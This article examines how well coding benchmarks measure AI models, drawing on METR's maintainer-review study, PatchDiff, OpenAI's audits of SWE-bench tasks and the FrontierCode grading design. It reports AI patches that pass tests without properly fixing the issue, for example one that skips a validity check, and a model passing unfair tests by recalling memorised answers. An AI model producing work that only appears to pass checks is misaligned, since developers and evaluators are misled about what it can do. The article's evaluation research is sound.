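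Many of the original tests were too strict. In one task, the issue reported that a setting had no effect, but the tests required a warning message whose exact wording was not in the issue. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and discarded any task in which at least one developer found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remainder became SWE-bench Verified. The developers rated every task for vague descriptions and for tests that reject valid solutions. The screening was less suited to finding tests that were too easy to pass, because developers could report those only in an additional comment.

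### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with maintainers' decisions. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues. Five AI models had written the patches, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

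METR concluded that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after a correction for inconsistent reviewing. For this correction, METR had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its corrected rate would be 50%. The test scores needed no correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

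On average, the share of patches that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers accepted. The correction, which divides the acceptance rate by 0.68, reduced this gap to 24.2 points. Dividing by 0.68 raises a rate by 47% of its original value, and here it added 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7 points, so the original acceptance rate was about 10.7 / 0.47, or 23%. The corrected rate was about 33%, and about 58% of patches passed the tests. Maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the passing patches before the correction and a little over 40% after it, so "roughly half" is a loose summary.

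### How far to trust the correction

Like the agreement ceiling for correlations, the correction allows for noise in the human reference. But it assumes that reviewers sometimes reject good patches and never accept bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that only about 41% of the model's patches were good, not 50%. The correction may therefore overstate how many of the models' patches are good.

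The correction could also be too small. The human patches were already part of the maintainers' projects, so the maintainers may have recognised some of them and accepted them more readily. If so, the human acceptance rate would have been below 68% without this advantage, and the models' corrected rates would have been higher.

The sample of 47 is also small, so the true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. That would put the corrected gap between roughly 16 and 29 points, which is substantial even at the low end. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

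The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge, and this second measure supports that conclusion. About 85% of the human patches were rated at least 80% of the way there, so this looser standard depends less on a reviewer's strictness. Before any correction, the share of AI patches that met it was still 23.8 percentage points below the share that passed the tests.

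### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions, which the tests are not designed to measure. They rejected some for breaking other code or not properly fixing the issue, which the tests are supposed to detect. Some of these rejections may have been mistakes, because the maintainers did not have their usual automatic tests to check their suspicions. METR told them only that the patches had passed an automatic grader.

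Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many of the newly passing ones fell short on quality. A developer who looked only at the tests would have overestimated the progress between the two models.

Models can also rank differently on the tests than in maintainers' judgement. METR estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, measuring length by how long a human programmer would need.

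| Model | Success judged by tests | Success judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first in both columns, but GPT-5 ranks second by the tests and joint last by maintainers' decisions. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality, which would explain the difference. The exact times are unreliable because most tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate beyond them.

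METR points out several other limits. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually revises a patch after review, so the study does not show that these models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. All five models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. On the other hand, the study was lenient in that METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect in a patch.

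The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The gap appeared to widen by 9.6 points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5, this trend was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the gap appeared to shrink.

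### Finding wrong patches with extra tests

Researchers can also look for faulty patches without asking maintainers. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three AI coding tools that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human programmer changed as part of the fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

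PatchDiff is a program for finding faults that the existing tests miss. It gives a language model the AI patch, the human patch and the relevant code, and prompts it to write a test that one patch passes and the other fails. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the AI patches that had passed the existing tests.

One of these patches was for a geometry program that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. When a certain setting was off, a bug made the program reject ordinary points too. The AI patch skipped the check whenever that setting was off. Ordinary points then worked and the patch passed the benchmark's tests, but the program no longer rejected points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff exposed the fault by trying to create such a point.

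A patch that behaves differently from the human one may still be correct, since an issue may allow more than one behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, inflating the tools' success rates by about six percentage points. The true share could be higher, because PatchDiff finds only differences that its tests trigger, and the researchers did not count doubtful cases as wrong.

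The estimate is well below the share of passing patches that METR's maintainers rejected. The two studies used different AI systems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better tests would close only part of the gap. Many of the remaining rejections probably concerned code quality.

### Tests that reject correct patches

METR also checked whether valid patches had failed the tests. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found valid work on only one issue (3.7%). METR therefore assumed in its main analysis that maintainers would reject every patch that failed, and adjusting for the 3.7% made little difference.

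OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports much more serious problems. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct patch did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one such task, the human patch had fixed three issues and the tests covered all three, but the model received the description of only one.

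The two results are less contradictory than they appear, because the samples were very different. OpenAI audited only tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and tasks with unfair tests are bound to be common in that group. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the full 500. METR's 27 issues came from a pilot and a later check, not a random sample. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%.

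The studies also counted different things. METR asked whether a particular failed patch was good enough to merge, and OpenAI asked whether a task's tests would reject correct solutions. If a task had unfair tests and the failed patch was also wrong, the case could count against the tests in OpenAI's audit but not in METR's study.

Overly strict tests can also reward memorisation, because a model that has seen the answer can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the issue did not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorised the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the human patch or exact details of the description for some tasks.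 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro.

It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. The engineers reviewed only tasks the filter picked out, so they could not find any broken tasks it missed.

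Some of the faults made the tests easier to pass. In 9.4% of all the tasks, the engineers chose low coverage as the main problem, meaning that an incomplete fix could pass. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The faults therefore do not lower every score by the same amount, and correcting them could change the ranking of models.

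### FrontierCode and the standard of a mergeable patch

Newer benchmarks are designed to measure maintainers' standards directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and wrote the criteria for deciding whether a patch is good enough to merge.

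Some criteria are ordinary tests. A language model can adapt these tests to the patch before they run, so that the patch isn't rejected over something like a function's name. Other checks limit which files a patch may change, or confirm that the model's own tests fail on the original code, since a test that passes on the faulty code has not detected the fault. An LLM judge assesses qualities such as readability.

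The maintainer marks each criterion as essential or desirable. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the total weight of the criteria it meets. For example, if the essential criteria carry 70% of the weight, readability 20% and another desirable criterion 10%, a patch that fails only on readability scores 80%.

One task required a new function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was correct, but would become wrong if someone later changed where the function sends its messages. The maintainer had set proper use of the function as an essential criterion, so the patch scored 0, although it would have passed an ordinary test of the program's output.

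Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, uses larger tasks from more projects and has 43% more essential criteria. It also emphasizes thoroughness more, for example by checking whether a model fixes the same bug in a second place that the request does not mention. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

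Fable's score of 49.1% does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of its patches. If Anthropic used the standard score, in which a patch that fails any essential criterion gets 0 and no patch can get more than 100%, then at least 49.1% of the patches must have met every essential criterion. The share could be considerably higher if many of those patches lost marks on desirable qualities.

Maintainers were closely involved in checking the grading. Each task's author tried to get a passing score with a deliberately bad patch, and wrote a valid alternative to check that the criteria did not reject it. They also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores were spread between 0 and 100%. An experienced developer and a Cognition researcher then reviewed the task. In version 2.0, Cognition largely kept this procedure and added stricter audits of the instructions, model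 solutions and criteria.

These checks can remove many of the faults that OpenAI found in older benchmarks, but they do not independently test whether the grades agree with maintainers' judgement. Lu, Pan and colleagues do not report how often the grades matched maintainers' separate decisions on the same AI patches. They report an 81% reduction in errors, but describe it in one place as fewer wrong patches accepted than in SWE-Bench Pro, and in another as fewer wrong acceptances and wrong rejections than in other leading benchmarks. The figure comes from an analysis of the models' attempts, and they do not say whether maintainers judged which patches were acceptable.

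In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had merged, so two maintainers might well disagree about what is essential. FrontierCode applies one maintainer's criteria consistently, which reduces noise but cannot show how widely other maintainers share them. A test like METR's, in which maintainers who had not written the criteria reviewed a sample of the graded patches, would help to measure that agreement.

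Outside researchers would find such a test hard to run because Lu, Pan and colleagues keep the tasks private to prevent models from memorising them. Cognition also uses the benchmark to promote its own models. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised a score of 50.0% on version 1.1, the third highest among the eight models that Cognition later compared on both versions. SWE-2 came sixth on version 2.0, with 23.9%, so the new criteria do not appear to favour Cognition's own model.
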